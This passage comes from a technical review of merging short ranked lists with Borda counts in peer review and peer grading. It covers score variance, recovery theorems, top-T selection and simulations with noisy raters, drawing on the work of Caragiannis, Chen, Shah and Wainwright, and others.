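All this error comes from differences between lists. With accurate raters, item 22 loses a point only when it shares a list with item 23, 24 or 25. On average it is paired with each of them 1.75 times, or 5.25 times in total, which leaves 36.75 of its 42 points. It scores 0.95 with only two such pairings and 0.79 with nine. The raters have ranked correctly in both cases, but none can see how strong their list is compared with the others.

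Naghizadeh and Liu give a more dramatic example, in which item 15 of 25 is placed in several weak lists, comes first in them and so ranks high in the merged order. This is possible but very unlikely. Item 15 has a 2% chance of coming first in any one list of seven. Its expected score is 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.067, so item 22's expected score of 0.875 is more than four standard deviations higher. Most errors in the merged order are swaps between items a few places apart.

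### What the independence assumption leaves out

In a regular assignment with m = 7, item 25 appears in exactly seven lists, so if three of them also contain a given item, only four are left for the others. Independent draws don't have this limit, so they produce runs of strong or weak opponents too often. For N = 25 and m = 7, the variance under a random regular assignment is about a fifth lower than the formula gives, and the standard deviations fall to about 0.040 for item 22 and 0.060 for items in the middle of the order.

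A carefully designed assignment can do much better. Caragiannis and colleagues (2014) show how to arrange seven items in seven lists of three so that every pair shares exactly one list. With accurate raters, each item's score then equals its percentile exactly, although the formula would give the middle item a standard deviation of 0.18. Such a design needs at least N−1 comparisons per item, so N can be at most m(m−1) + 1.

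Two items' scores also depend on each other, because the items may share lists. The same paper gives the expected difference in points between two items that are d places apart and share λ lists:

(m(m−1) − λ)(d−1)/(N−2) + λ.

For neighbours, d = 1 and the first term disappears, so the better item's expected lead is λ points, one for each list that contains both. Every other item is either better than both or worse than both, so it can separate them only by chance. If two neighbours share no list, their order in the merged ranking is random. This is true of roughly one pair in ten with 25 items in lists of seven.

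When two items share a list, the other items in it affect both about equally, which makes their scores easier to compare. Taking shared lists into account lowers the chance that items 22 and 23 swap from 24% to about 20%. Neighbours in a large group rarely share a list, so their order is mostly close to random, but a swap there moves each item only one place among thousands.

These dependencies make exact proofs hard, and the 2014 paper needed special tools to handle them. In their 2016 paper, Caragiannis and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming infinitely many students, which makes independence exact. For accurate graders ranking lists of six, their predicted pair recovery differed by 0.01 percentage points from the recovery in simulated exams of 10,000 students. Independence is therefore a safe assumption for a very large class, but slightly pessimistic for a group of 25.

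Random assignment matters more than independence. If an organiser matches proposals to reviewers by topic, proposals on the same topic appear in the same list more often than they would under random assignment. Proposals in a strong topic then score below their percentile in the whole group, and those in a weak topic score above it. More reviews do not correct this, because every additional list has the same bias.

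### Raters who make mistakes

When raters err, an item's expected normalised score is its average probability of being placed above a random opponent. Chen and colleagues proved that, when every possible list is equally likely to be observed, the Borda total is an unbiased estimate of this average up to a fixed multiple, whatever form the errors take. But the average no longer equals the item's percentile, because the best item loses some comparisons it should win and the worst wins some it should lose, so both their expected scores move towards 0.5.

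In a field experiment by Caragiannis and colleagues, 136 students each ranked six invented exam papers. The researchers recorded how often a paper that deserved one rank was given another, which gives the average points earned by papers deserving each rank. They also simulated graders with a variant of the Mallows model, in which each grader judges a pair correctly with a probability between 0.5 and 1.

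| Correct place in the list | Accurate raters | Students | Simulated graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.88 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.43 | 3.59 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.75 |

With graders like these students, the expected normalised score is only about 0.78 for the best paper in a class and 0.22 for the worst. The first paper's lead over the second shrinks from 1 point to 0.45. The students were ranking papers for the first time, so practised reviewers may do better, though real proposals may have no clear correct order.

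Raters' mistakes pull expected scores towards the middle, and the kind of mistake determines which items are most affected. If each rater has a 10% chance of returning a random order, the expected gap between any two neighbours shrinks by 10%. Raters who only confuse items of similar merit mainly affect scores at the ends. Naghizadeh and Liu model such raters by adding a normal error with a standard deviation of 2.5 places to their judgement of each item. Expected scores barely move in the middle of the order, where mistakes in the two directions cancel. Item 25, the best, can only be misplaced downwards, so its expected score falls to 0.95 and its expected lead over item 24 shrinks from 0.042 to 0.025. Raters who deliberately reverse their lists also pull scores towards the middle, and more strongly than those who rank at random.

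Mistakes also add to the variance. The total variance of an item's points in a list is the variance due to the opponents it draws plus the average variance due to the rater once those opponents are fixed. For the rater's part, Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, derive a formula for the variance of item a's place among a fixed set of items:

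Σ p(b)[1 − p(b)] + Σ [p(b, c) − p(b)p(c)].

Here p(b) is the chance that a rater places a above b, and p(b, c) is the chance that the rater places a above both b and c. The first sum runs over all opponents b, and the second over all ordered pairs of different opponents. If raters are accurate, every term is zero. The second sum measures how strongly a rater's mistakes are correlated, which matters because someone who misjudges one proposal tends to misplace it against several others.

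Error rates on single pairs therefore determine an item's expected score but not the spread of that score. In the same paper's example with three items, half the raters place item a first and half place it last. Item a then beats each opponent with probability 1/2, as it would if every order were equally common, but the variance of its place is 1 instead of 2/3. Two proposals with the same average support can thus have scores of very different reliability, depending on whether reviewers are unsure or strongly divided.

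Rater error adds the most variation to the scores of items that are least affected by which other items share their lists, such as the best item. In the earlier example of 25 items in lists of seven, if the lists are independent and each rater has a 10% chance of returning a random order, the standard deviation rises from 0.068 to 0.076 for the middle item, from 0.045 to 0.072 for item 22, and from 0 to 0.069 for the best item. The chance that items 22 and 23 swap places rises from 24% to about 36%. Scores at the top are then only slightly more precise than those in the middle.

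## Theorems: how much of the true order short lists can recover

The merged order contains errors even when raters are accurate, because different items are compared against different sets of rivals. The number of unavoidable errors depends partly on which items share a list, and partly on whether the goal is to recover the whole order, the order of most pairs or only the top T items.

### Certain recovery requires every pair to share a list

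If no rater ranks both of two neighbouring items, Borda scores order them at random, as the section on probability showed. No other method of merging the lists can do better, because swapping the two items' true places would leave every accurate list unchanged. An organiser who wants to recover the order with certainty must therefore put every pair of items together in at least one list, as Caragiannis and colleagues pointed out in 2014.

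An item in a regular assignment has m(m−1) comparisons, so this requires m(m−1) ≥ N−1. The smallest list length that satisfies this is 6 for a group of 25, 11 for 100, 33 for 1,000 and 101 for 10,000.

For seven items, lists of three are just long enough. Apart from the numbering of the items, the 2014 paper uses these seven lists:

{1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 7}, {5, 6, 1}, {6, 7, 2}, {7, 1, 3}.

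Every pair of numbers appears together in exactly one list. If 7 is the best item and 1 the worst, item 4 beats 1 and 2 in the first list and 3 in the third, and loses its other three comparisons. It gets 3 points, one for each item below it in the true order. The paper gives a similar construction for p² + p + 1 items in lists of p + 1, for any prime p. This covers 13 items in lists of 4, 31 in lists of 6 and 993 in lists of 32.

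A group of 25 doesn't fit this pattern, but lists of six still work. Number the proposals and their authors from 0 to 24, and let author i rank proposals i+1, i+2, i+3, i+7, i+11 and i+14, starting again at 0 after 24. Every pair then shares a list, and nobody ranks their own proposal. However, each proposal shares two lists with six of the others. Plain Borda points count those comparisons twice, so they can put two proposals in the wrong order even if every author ranks accurately. Counting each pair once fixes this, because a proposal's score is then the number of proposals below it.

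A funder can also bring in outside reviewers, so the number of raters need not equal the number of proposals. A list of m proposals covers m(m−1)/2 pairs, so covering all N(N−1)/2 pairs of N proposals takes at least N(N−1)/(m(m−1)) reviewers. In *On Ordinal Covering of Proposals Using Balanced Incomplete Block Designs*, Oruç and Atmaca (2009) construct assignments that reach this minimum whenever N is the square of m and m is a prime or a power of a prime. For example, 30 reviewers with five proposals each can cover all 300 pairs of 25 proposals exactly once. With 100 proposals and lists of seven, covering every pair takes at least 236 reviewers, more than twice the number of applicants.

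*JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) notes that covering every pair guarantees the right order only if the raters' comparisons are consistent with one another. If raters make mistakes, comparing each pair once is not enough to be certain of the order.

### A guarantee for most pairs in a group of any size

An organiser who accepts some errors can use much shorter lists. In their 2014 paper, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that Borda points recover most pairs in the right order, and that the proven share depends on m but not on N. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

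- Every rater ranks accurately.
- The assignment is regular, and the organiser places the items in it at random.
- Lists have at least three items, and N is at least 3m(m−1) + 2.

If no two items share more than one list, the expected pair recovery is at least 1 − O(1/m), so the expected share of reversed pairs is at most a constant divided by m. For any other regular assignment, the expected pair recovery is at least 1 − O(1/√m).

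The proof looks at one pair of items at a time.

1. Take two items that are d places apart and find the expected lead of the better one. The formula in the section on probability shows that this lead is roughly m(m−1) times the share of the ranking that lies between them. Items a tenth of the ranking apart have about the same expected lead in a class of 1,000 as in a class of 100,000, which is why N drops out of the result.
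2. Now reveal the true places of their opponents one by one, and update the expected lead after each. The successive values form a martingale, a sequence in which the best forecast of the next value is always the current one. It starts at the expected lead and ends at the actual lead. One opponent can move it by at most twice the number of times that opponent appears in the two items' lists.
3. A martingale with small steps rarely ends far from where it started. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives a limit: the chance of a fall of t or more is at most exp(−t²/(2S)), where S is the sum of the squared maximum steps. Setting t equal to the expected lead limits the chance that the worse item draws level or finishes ahead.
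4. Add up these limits over all pairs. If no two items share more than one list, S is at most 16m(m−1), and the limit on a swap becomes small once the items are more than a few multiples of 1/m of the ranking apart. Only a share of pairs proportional to 1/m is closer than that.

When the same items repeatedly appear together, each revealed opponent can change the lead much more. In the extreme case, seven raters all rank the same seven proposals. If the raters are accurate, their lists are identical, and six of the seven add nothing. Each proposal is compared with only six different opponents instead of up to 42, so its score is much less precise, and the share of reversed pairs falls only as 1/√m.

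The theorem holds even if the lists don't connect the whole group. An organiser could randomly split a class of 1,001 into 143 groups of seven, use the seven-item design in each, and merge the scores. Because the groups are random, beating the six others in one group is good evidence of beating most of the class. NSF's rule against separate subgroups matters more when the subgroups differ in quality, for example when the organiser forms them by topic.

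Random assignments usually contain a few pairs that share two lists, so the stronger guarantee doesn't strictly cover such assignments. Caragiannis and colleagues expected the guarantee to hold for them too but could not prove it.

### The constants are about a hundred times too large

The O notation omits the constants, which matter for lists of seven. In the stronger guarantee, the share of reversed pairs is at most 16√(3π)/m, or about 49/m. This bound exceeds 100% for every m below 50, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the list lengths that reviewers use. Guessing recovers half the pairs, and the guarantee is better than that only from m = 99. In the weaker guarantee, the constant is 48√(2π), or about 120, and the lists would need 14,477 items before the guaranteed share of recovered pairs rose above zero.

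Some of this loss comes from rounding in the last line of the proof. The line before it gives a positive guarantee from m = 13 and beats guessing from m = 23. Most of the remaining loss comes from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which allows for the worst possible steps. For example, suppose each list has seven papers, and two papers that never share a list are a quarter of the way from the top and from the bottom of a very large class. The inequality shows only that the chance of a swap is at most 72%. Treating each paper's 42 comparisons as independent gives a chance of about one in a million.

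The variance of the scores gives a more useful estimate. In a large group, the difference between the scores of two items near percentile q has a standard deviation of about √(2q(1−q)/(m(m−1))). Treating that difference as normal and adding up the chances of a swap over all pairs gives

share of reversed pairs ≈ √π / (4√(m(m−1))), or about 0.44/m.

| List length m | Guarantee in the theorem | Guarantee before the final rounding | Normal estimate |
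|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | none | 93.2% |
| 13 | none | 4.5% | 96.5% |
| 25 | none | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 78.9% | 99.1% |
| 100 | 50.9% | 89.7% | 99.6% |

The last column is an approximation for accurate raters, not a theorem, but it agrees closely with simulations. The theorem correctly describes how recovery improves with m, but its constant is about 110 times too large.

The condition on N also excludes small groups. With lists of seven, the theorem requires at least 128 items, so it doesn't cover the groups of 25 to 40 proposals in the NSF trial.

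### Borda is the best way to use an item's own ranks, if raters are accurate

A Borda total depends only on the sum of an item's ranks, so it discards some information. Caragiannis and colleagues (2016) asked whether a rule that uses all the ranks could do better. They call an item's m ranks, sorted from best to worst, its type. With lists of six, there are 462 possible types but only 31 Borda totals. A type-ordering rule fixes an order of the types in advance, ranks the items by that order and breaks ties at random. Borda is one such rule. Another might put every item with three first places above every item with two.

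They proved that no type-ordering rule beats Borda when the number of items is infinite, the assignment is random and every rater is accurate. Their proof rests on a simple property of accurate lists. An item at percentile q beats each random opponent with probability q, so the chance that it gets a particular type with a total of B points is

(a number that depends only on the type) × q^B × (1−q)^(m(m−1)−B).

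When you compare two items, the first factor cancels, so the total B contains everything the ranks reveal about q.

The two papers from the first section have ranks 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, which give them 20 and 21 points. If we know that one is at the 80th percentile and the other at the 60th, and the graders are accurate, the odds that the second paper is better are (0.8 × 0.4)/(0.6 × 0.2), or about 2.7 to 1. The first paper's three first places don't help it, because accurate graders also ranked it fifth and sixth, which they would do only if those lists contained better papers.

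The result holds for any weighting of the pairs, so Borda is also the best type-ordering rule if the organiser cares only about pairs that include an item from the top 10%. It extends to top-T accuracy too, because an item with a higher total is always more likely to belong to the top T.

But type-ordering rules ignore which opponents an item met. A rule that follows chains of comparisons can use that information. If x beats y in one list and y beats z in another, x must be better than z. In the 2014 simulations, a rule of this kind beat Borda once lists had six or more items, when assignments were random and raters were accurate. Borda did better as soon as raters made mistakes, because one wrong comparison can lead to more errors along a chain.

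Borda is also no longer the best of the type-ordering rules when graders make mistakes. With accurate graders, a paper at the 50th percentile is 100,000 times as likely to come last in a list of six as a paper at the 95th, so a single last place nearly rules out a top paper. If each grader has a 10% chance of returning a random order, it is less than three times as likely. The best rule then gives less weight to a last place among several good ranks, while Borda still subtracts the full five points.

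To find the best rule for imperfect graders, Caragiannis and colleagues start with a table of how often graders place a paper of each correct rank at each position. From this they calculate, for every two types, which order gets more pairs of papers right. They then look for the ordering of all 462 types that best agrees with these pairwise results. They did this for lists of six papers and for four kinds of graders: students in the 2015 field experiment, students in a second experiment in 2016, and two simulated populations.

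The best rule beat Borda by only 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points of pair recovery. For pairs that included a paper from the top 10%, the advantage ranged from 0.4 points with the 2015 students to 3.5 points with one simulated population. Graders in that population sometimes give a paper a completely random score, so a single bad rank can be misleading. To get even these gains, an organiser would need to know how the raters err, though according to the study, a small sample of raters is enough for a good estimate.

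A simpler change is to keep adding up points but space them unequally. In *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation*, Caragiannis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2016) study how to choose the spacing when the organiser already knows part of the true order, for instance from expert grades on some of the papers. The best spacing produces the merged order closest to the known part.

### Choosing the top T depends on the gap at the cut-off

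A funder with money for T proposals needs to choose the right T and cares less about their order. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) analyses this problem for lists of two, where an item's Borda points are the number of comparisons it wins. In the paper's model, each pair has r chances to be compared, and each chance leads to a comparison with probability p, so each of the N items takes part in about Npr comparisons.

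They assume nothing about how raters err. Each pair has its own win probability, and these probabilities need not fit together into any consistent order. An item's true score is its average chance of beating a random item, and the true top T are the T items with the highest scores. The difficulty then depends on the gap between the true scores of items T and T+1:

- If the gap is at least 8√(ln N / (Npr)), counting wins selects exactly the right T items with probability at least 1 − 1/N¹⁴.
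- If the gap may be as small as one seventh of √(ln N / (Npr)), every method has win probabilities for which it fails at least one time in seven. This part requires at least seven items and enough comparisons that few items are left out.

The second result holds even if the organiser knows that the win probabilities follow one consistent order. So a more sophisticated method can improve on counting wins by at most a constant factor. That factor could be large, because the two limits on the gap differ by a factor of 56, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the factor.

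Recovering the complete order is much harder, because every gap between neighbours' scores has to be large enough. If each comparison is right with the same probability, ½ + γ, those gaps are only 2γ/N. Shah and Wainwright's condition then requires on the order of N³ ln N / γ² comparisons. There are only about N²/2 pairs, so raters would have to compare each pair many times, and more times as N grew.

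*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) gives a similar condition for the top T within any chosen subset of the items. Each item's score is its chance of beating a random member of that subset. The condition would suit a competition in which only some of the players take part. The gap this condition requires shrinks more slowly as the number of items grows.

#### From pairs to lists of m

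Chen and colleagues extended the result to longer lists. In their model, every possible group of m items has r chances to be ranked, each chance produces a list with probability p, and all the lists are independent. Each group has its own unknown distribution of rankings, so they again make no assumption about the raters' errors.

Let R be the expected number of lists that contain a given item, and let the points run from 1 for first place down to 0 for last. If the gap at the cut-off is at least α√(ln N / R), the chance that Borda selects even one wrong item is at most

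T(N−T) × N^(−α²/4).

This chance approaches zero as the group grows if α is above 2√2 (about 2.8). For lists of two, the result also improves on Shah and Wainwright's guarantee, reducing the constant from 8 to about 4 if the organiser observes every pair.

In the other direction, Chen and colleagues proved that if the gap may be smaller than a certain multiple of √(ln N / R), any method can fail at least one time in seven. They describe the two conditions as almost matching because they have the same form, but the constants differ more as lists get longer. For lists of seven, N = 100 and T = 20, the constants differ by a factor of about 90, which means a factor of about 8,000 in the number of reviews.

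In a typical funding round with accurate raters and N = 100, the gap between neighbours is 1/99. Bringing the error bound down to 10% for T = 20 would take about 380,000 reviews per proposal. Chen and colleagues also treat approximate selection, which allows up to h wrong items among the T. The relevant gap then runs from item T−h to item T+h. Allowing four wrong choices among the twenty reduces the requirement to about 5,800 reviews per proposal, which is still impractical.

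Much of this demand comes from the sampling, not the Borda count. In this model each item appears in a random number of lists, and the method uses raw totals, so an item can win a place by appearing often. For an accurately ranked item at the 80th percentile with lists of seven, about 96% of the variance in its total comes from the varying number of lists and 4% from which opponents it happens to face. A regular assignment, which puts every item in the same number of lists, removes the 96%. In simulations with ten items in lists of four, Chen and colleagues found that Borda fell furthest behind a model-based method when lists were scarce, and that correcting for how often each group had been ranked compensated for this.

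Exact selection is unrealistic even with a regular assignment. With 100 proposals and lists of seven, item 81's expected total is 0.4 points higher than item 80's, while each total has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. As a group grows, pair recovery stays the same but the gap at the cut-off shrinks. So the same lists can put more than 90% of pairs in the right order and still have almost no chance of selecting exactly the right twenty.

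#### Which points to award

Chen and colleagues also showed that, under the Plackett–Luce model, the spacing of the points matters less than one might expect. In this model, a list is filled from the top, and each place goes to one of the remaining items with probability proportional to its hidden weight. With three items of weights 3, 2 and 1, the heaviest comes first with probability 3/6 and the next heaviest then comes second with probability 2/3, so a rater returns the correct order a third of the time.

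If the lists follow this model, any points that never increase from one place to the next give expected scores in the order of the weights. Equal steps meet this condition, and so does 1 point for first place and nothing for the others. The choice of points therefore affects only how many lists are needed before the totals reliably match that order.

In their simulation with ten items, the scale that fell in equal steps from 1 to 0 selected the wrong top items least often of the eight scales tested. One of the others also had equal steps but gave last place a positive score, as the scale from m to 1 does. Such a scale is expected to do worse when items appear in different numbers of lists.

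They also tested the methods on real data, 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi. From random lists of seven, Borda identified the top three more reliably than the method based on Plackett–Luce. The comparison favours Borda somewhat, because the "true" order was computed by applying Borda to all 5,000 complete rankings.

### Random subsets or favourites

If there is no true order and voters want different things, the natural target is the result that complete rankings would have given. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2020) compares two ways to approximate that result, which are to ask each voter to rank m candidates drawn at random or to rank their m favourites.

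Random subsets give the right Borda scores in expectation, up to a constant factor, even if each voter ranks only two candidates. A candidate in place j of a voter's complete ranking is above N−j of the other N−1, so it beats a random opponent with probability (N−j)/(N−1). This probability is the candidate's Borda score from the complete ranking, N−j, divided by the constant N−1. Bentert and Skowron divide each candidate's points by the number of voters who ranked it, so a candidate doesn't score higher just because more voters ranked it.

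The random error shrinks slowly as more people vote. One example, with 21 candidates and lists of two, gives about 72,000 as the number of voters needed to estimate the winner's score within 1% with probability 0.999. That seems far too low. Each candidate would appear in only about 6,900 lists. If the winner beats a random opponent only slightly more than half the time, which the example allows, its estimated share of wins has a standard deviation of 0.006, more than the permitted error of 0.005. About a million voters would be needed.

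When voters list only their favourites, some error remains however many people vote, because nobody reports how they rank the other candidates. Bentert and Skowron calculate the best possible guarantee for such ballots, assuming the unreported rankings are as unfavourable as possible. If each voter lists their m favourites out of N candidates, the chosen candidate is guaranteed only about m/N of the true winner's Borda score, which is 14% for seven favourites out of 50.

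Real preferences are rarely that unfavourable, so they also simulated elections with 50 candidates, lists of two, five or eight, and up to 1,000 voters. Random subsets did clearly better when voters' preferences had some structure, for example when voters and candidates had positions on a line and voters preferred the closest candidates. Favourites did better when every ranking was equally likely. With random subsets, a few hundred voters were usually enough to find a candidate with nearly the highest score. This test is lenient because a method can pass by choosing a close runner-up.

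Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, determined exactly which points-based voting rules an organiser can compute from rankings of small subsets of the candidates. Borda needs unusually little from each voter, because rankings of pairs are enough. For plurality, which counts only first places, no method can reliably find the winner even if the organiser knows how the whole population ranks every subset that leaves out just one candidate.

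A case with three candidates shows why. In one electorate, half the voters rank a, b, c and half rank c, b, a. In another, half rank b, a, c and half rank c, a, b. Every pair splits evenly in both electorates, so they look identical in lists of two. But half the voters rank a first in the first electorate, and none do in the second. Borda gives all three candidates the same score in both, so it loses nothing by using only pairs.

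Halpern and colleagues also found that, in the worst case, the number of pairs one must ask about to beat a random guess at the Borda winner by a fixed margin grows as N². This resembles the limit for neighbours that never share a list, but here the missing pairs can change the winner, not just the order of two neighbours.

The favourable results for random subsets depend on having many voters per candidate. With 1,000 voters, 50 candidates and lists of two, each candidate appears in about 40 lists. When applicants review one another, there is one rater per item, so each item appears in only m lists however many people apply.

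## Simulations: recovery with accurate and with noisy raters

The proved guarantees are not useful for lists of seven or eight items, so most of what is known about recovery at those lengths comes from simulation. In each simulation, the researcher fixes a true order, generates the raters' lists, merges them and counts the errors.

### A hundred telescope applications

Merrifield and Saari simulated a round of 100 applications, about as many as a single panel assessed at the time. Each applicant ranked m of the others honestly, but could not distinguish applications within ten places of each other in the true order. They plotted each application's normalised score against its true place.

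They reported that even lists of two do "a reasonable job" of picking out the top applications. But with two reviews in lists of two, an application can score only 0, 0.5 or 1, and about a third of the applications get each score. A short calculation for the same set-up places eight or nine of the true best ten among the 33 or so that score 1. An observatory with time for ten would have to draw lots among those 33, and could expect to get only two or three of the true best ten.

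By m = 8 the scatter had shrunk to about the size of the referees' own uncertainty. The variance formula from the section on probability gives a similar figure, a standard deviation of six or seven places for an application in the middle. Longer lists can reduce the error even below the ten places within which referees can't tell two applications apart. This happens if the referees guess independently in those cases, because their guesses then average out.

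Naghizadeh and Liu ran a similar test for the NSF scheme with accurate raters. They averaged the results for different list lengths over 100,000 random assignments and concluded that a moderate m is enough to select the top proposals with high accuracy. The averaging weakens this conclusion. When raters are accurate, the random assignment is the only source of error, and averaging over 100,000 assignments removes nearly all of it. Even with lists of two, an item's average score equals its percentile. The test therefore confirms that the method is unbiased, but a funder makes only one assignment per round and needs to know how large the error from a single assignment can be.

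### Pair recovery by list length

Caragiannis and colleagues measured this in their 2014 paper, with about 1,000 exam papers, accurate graders and 50 runs for each setting. They tried three ways of distributing the papers. The first was a random regular assignment. The second split the class into separate groups and, within each group, put every pair of papers together in exactly one list. For m = 3 this meant 143 copies of the seven-paper design from the previous section. In the third, which we call closed groups, m students all ranked the same m papers.

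| List length m | Random assignment | Every pair in a group shares one list | Closed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.3% | 73.5% | 66.8% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 83.2% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 87.7% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 92.0% | 92.1% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 94.1% | 84.3% |
| 12 | 96.3% | 96.6% | 87.3% |

Under random assignment, the share of reversed pairs falls from 26.7% to 12.5% to 5.8% as m goes from 2 to 4 to 8. Each doubling of m slightly more than halves the errors, close to what the theorem's 1/m pattern suggests. For lists of eight, the more exact form of the normal estimate 0.44/m predicts that 94.1% of pairs will be in the correct order, almost the same as in the simulation. In a class of 1,026, an error rate of 5.8% still means about 30,000 reversed pairs.

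You can check the figure for lists of two by hand. In a very large class, a third of all pairs tie, and random tie-breaking orders half of these correctly. Another four-ninths of the pairs differ by one step on the scale, and the better paper is ahead in 80% of them. In the remaining two-ninths, one paper scores 1 and the other 0, and the better paper is ahead 95% of the time. In total, 11/15 of the pairs, or 73.3%, are in the correct order.

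The results barely changed when Caragiannis and colleagues increased the class size to as many as 10,000. They did not test classes of 25 or 40, where chance matters more in any single round.

### Why closed groups waste reviews

With lists of eight, closed groups recover 84.3% of pairs, ten percentage points less than a random assignment with the same amount of work per student. The repeated lists add nothing because each paper is compared with only seven others, instead of up to 56.

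The number of different opponents each paper has accounts for almost all of the difference in recovery between closed groups and random lists. Closed groups of three and random lists of two both give each paper two opponents, and their recovery rates are 73.1% and 73.3%. Closed groups of twelve give each paper eleven opponents and recover 87.3%, while random lists of four give up to twelve and recover 87.5%. Students in closed groups of twelve read three times as many papers as students with random lists of four, for almost the same recovery rate.

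Closed groups would lose less in practice than in this comparison, because Caragiannis and colleagues tested them only with accurate graders. When graders make mistakes, a second and third reading of the same papers helps to average out the errors.

In a class of 1,000, the specially designed groups do no better than a random assignment, because a random assignment seldom puts the same two papers together twice. Spreading the comparisons evenly matters more in a group of 25. If each item appears in seven lists of seven, it has 42 comparisons against only 24 possible opponents, so many comparisons are repeats however the organiser distributes the items.

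### Two rival rules and noisy raters

Caragiannis and colleagues compared Borda with two rules that use more of the information in the lists. The first, random serial dictatorship (RSD), goes through the lists in random order and copies each pairwise result into the merged order unless it contradicts something already there. It then adds everything that follows from chains of these results and settles the remaining pairs by coin tosses, adding the consequences of each toss as it goes.

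The other rule, MC4, uses a random walk over the items. Each step picks another item at random and moves to it if more lists rank it above the current item than below. Otherwise, the walk stays at the current item. Items where the walk spends more time in the long run rank higher.

To simulate mistakes, the researchers gave every student a quality q between 0.5 and 1, which determined both the true rank of the student's own paper and their skill as a grader. For each pair of papers in the bundle, the student picks the right order with probability q and the wrong one with probability 1 − q. If the choices form a cycle, the student starts again. This procedure produces lists that follow the Mallows model. A noise level of 30% means the qualities are spread evenly between 0.7 and 1. The simulations used 1,000 papers and random assignments.

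| Noise level | Borda, m = 5 | RSD, m = 5 | MC4, m = 5 | Borda, m = 8 | RSD, m = 8 | MC4, m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| 10% | 89.6% | 88.4% | 88.8% | 93.9% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 88.6% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 93.5% | 89.6% | 89.8% |
| 30% | 87.1% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 92.6% | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 84.9% | 75.1% | 81.2% | 91.1% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
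| 50% | 81.6% | 70.2% | 78.4% | 88.3% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

With accurate graders, the other two methods beat Borda because they use chains of comparisons. Borda already beats both at 10% noise, and at 50% noise it leads RSD by 14 points with lists of eight items.

Noise affects RSD most because RSD never revises a comparison it has accepted. If an early list contains a wrong comparison, RSD copies it, derives further wrong comparisons from it, and then rejects later lists that contradict them. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which lists come first. In 500 runs at 50% noise, RSD's recovery rate varied widely, while Borda's varied about as little as it did with accurate graders. MC4 is less fragile because it takes a majority over the lists that contain both papers. But with 1,000 papers in lists of eight, only about one pair in eighteen shares a list, and for most of those pairs the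 majority is a single grader.

In a Borda total, a wrong comparison takes one point from the better paper and gives one to the worse. Each paper's total comes from 56 comparisons, so a single mistake changes it little, and mistakes by different graders partly cancel.

Very few mistakes are enough to reverse the result. At 10% noise the average q is 0.95. A grader of that quality reverses an average of about 0.4 pairs out of the 28 in a list of eight, or roughly one pair in every two or three lists. Few human reviewers could be that accurate, so the rivals' advantage with perfect graders has little practical value.

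The same arithmetic also makes the highest noise level look less severe. A grader with q = 0.75 gets each pair wrong a quarter of the time on the first attempt, but restarting after every cycle removes many of the worst lists. The remaining lists have about 3 wrong pairs out of 28, or 11%. Borda's 88.3% at 50% noise therefore comes from a class with some nearly random graders, but the middling ones are fairly good.

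Longer lists can make up for much of this noise. Lists of eight at 40% noise recover 91.1% of pairs, slightly more than lists of five from perfect graders. For lists of twelve, Borda recovers 95.5% at 20% noise. The researchers have no results for lists of twelve at higher noise levels because their program took too long to find choices without a cycle.

They also tried rules that give more weight to lists from students whose own papers rank high. Those students are the better graders in this model, but the rules brought no significant improvement. The authors attribute this to m being so small, since a handful of reviews per paper provides little data for estimating a grader's reliability.

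RSD's second weakness appears even with perfect graders. In the designed groups with lists of eight, its recovery drops from 97.2% to 72.8%, because no chain of comparisons connects papers in different groups. Borda doesn't need such a chain as long as the groups are random.

### Rules that fit a model

Other methods assume a probability model of how raters produce lists, then look for the order or hidden weights that make the observed lists most probable. In *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, Raman and Joachims (2014) adapted several such models to student grading, including Mallows and Plackett–Luce, and extended them to estimate each grader's reliability. Under Plackett–Luce, losing to a strong item lowers an item's estimated weight less than losing to a weak one. Borda scores ignore the strength of an item's opponents, so in principle a model-based method can correct for an unlucky draw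 where Borda can't.

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) simulated conditions close to those of peer review in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*. Each round had 100 raters and 100 items, with every rater ranking ten items and every item appearing in ten lists. They drew 50 rounds from a Mallows model and 50 from Plackett–Luce. For each model, the method built for it came closer to the true order than Borda and the other rules did. For Mallows, that method is Kemeny's rule, which picks the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the raters' lists.

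These wins came under favourable conditions, since the method used the right model and, at least in the Plackett–Luce rounds, the raters were very accurate. With Berker and colleagues' weights, when two items are ten places apart, a rater puts the better one first more than 99% of the time. In a typical list of ten, a rater reverses only about one of the 45 pairs.

The advantage disappeared on real lists. Berker and colleagues took the rankings from two rounds of applicant review at the ALMA telescope, with 1,635 and 1,729 proposals in lists of ten. Since nobody knows the true order, they split the reviewers into two random halves, merged each half's lists separately and measured how much the two results disagreed. Borda, the Plackett–Luce method and a set of points tuned to minimise this disagreement all did about equally well. Kemeny's rule did notably worse, perhaps partly because its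 best order is so hard to compute that the researchers stopped the search after 15 minutes per split. Dropping each proposal's best and worst rank before adding up the points, a change that ALMA's staff had considered, made the halves disagree more. The rules compared similarly when the researchers looked only at which 240 proposals ranked highest.

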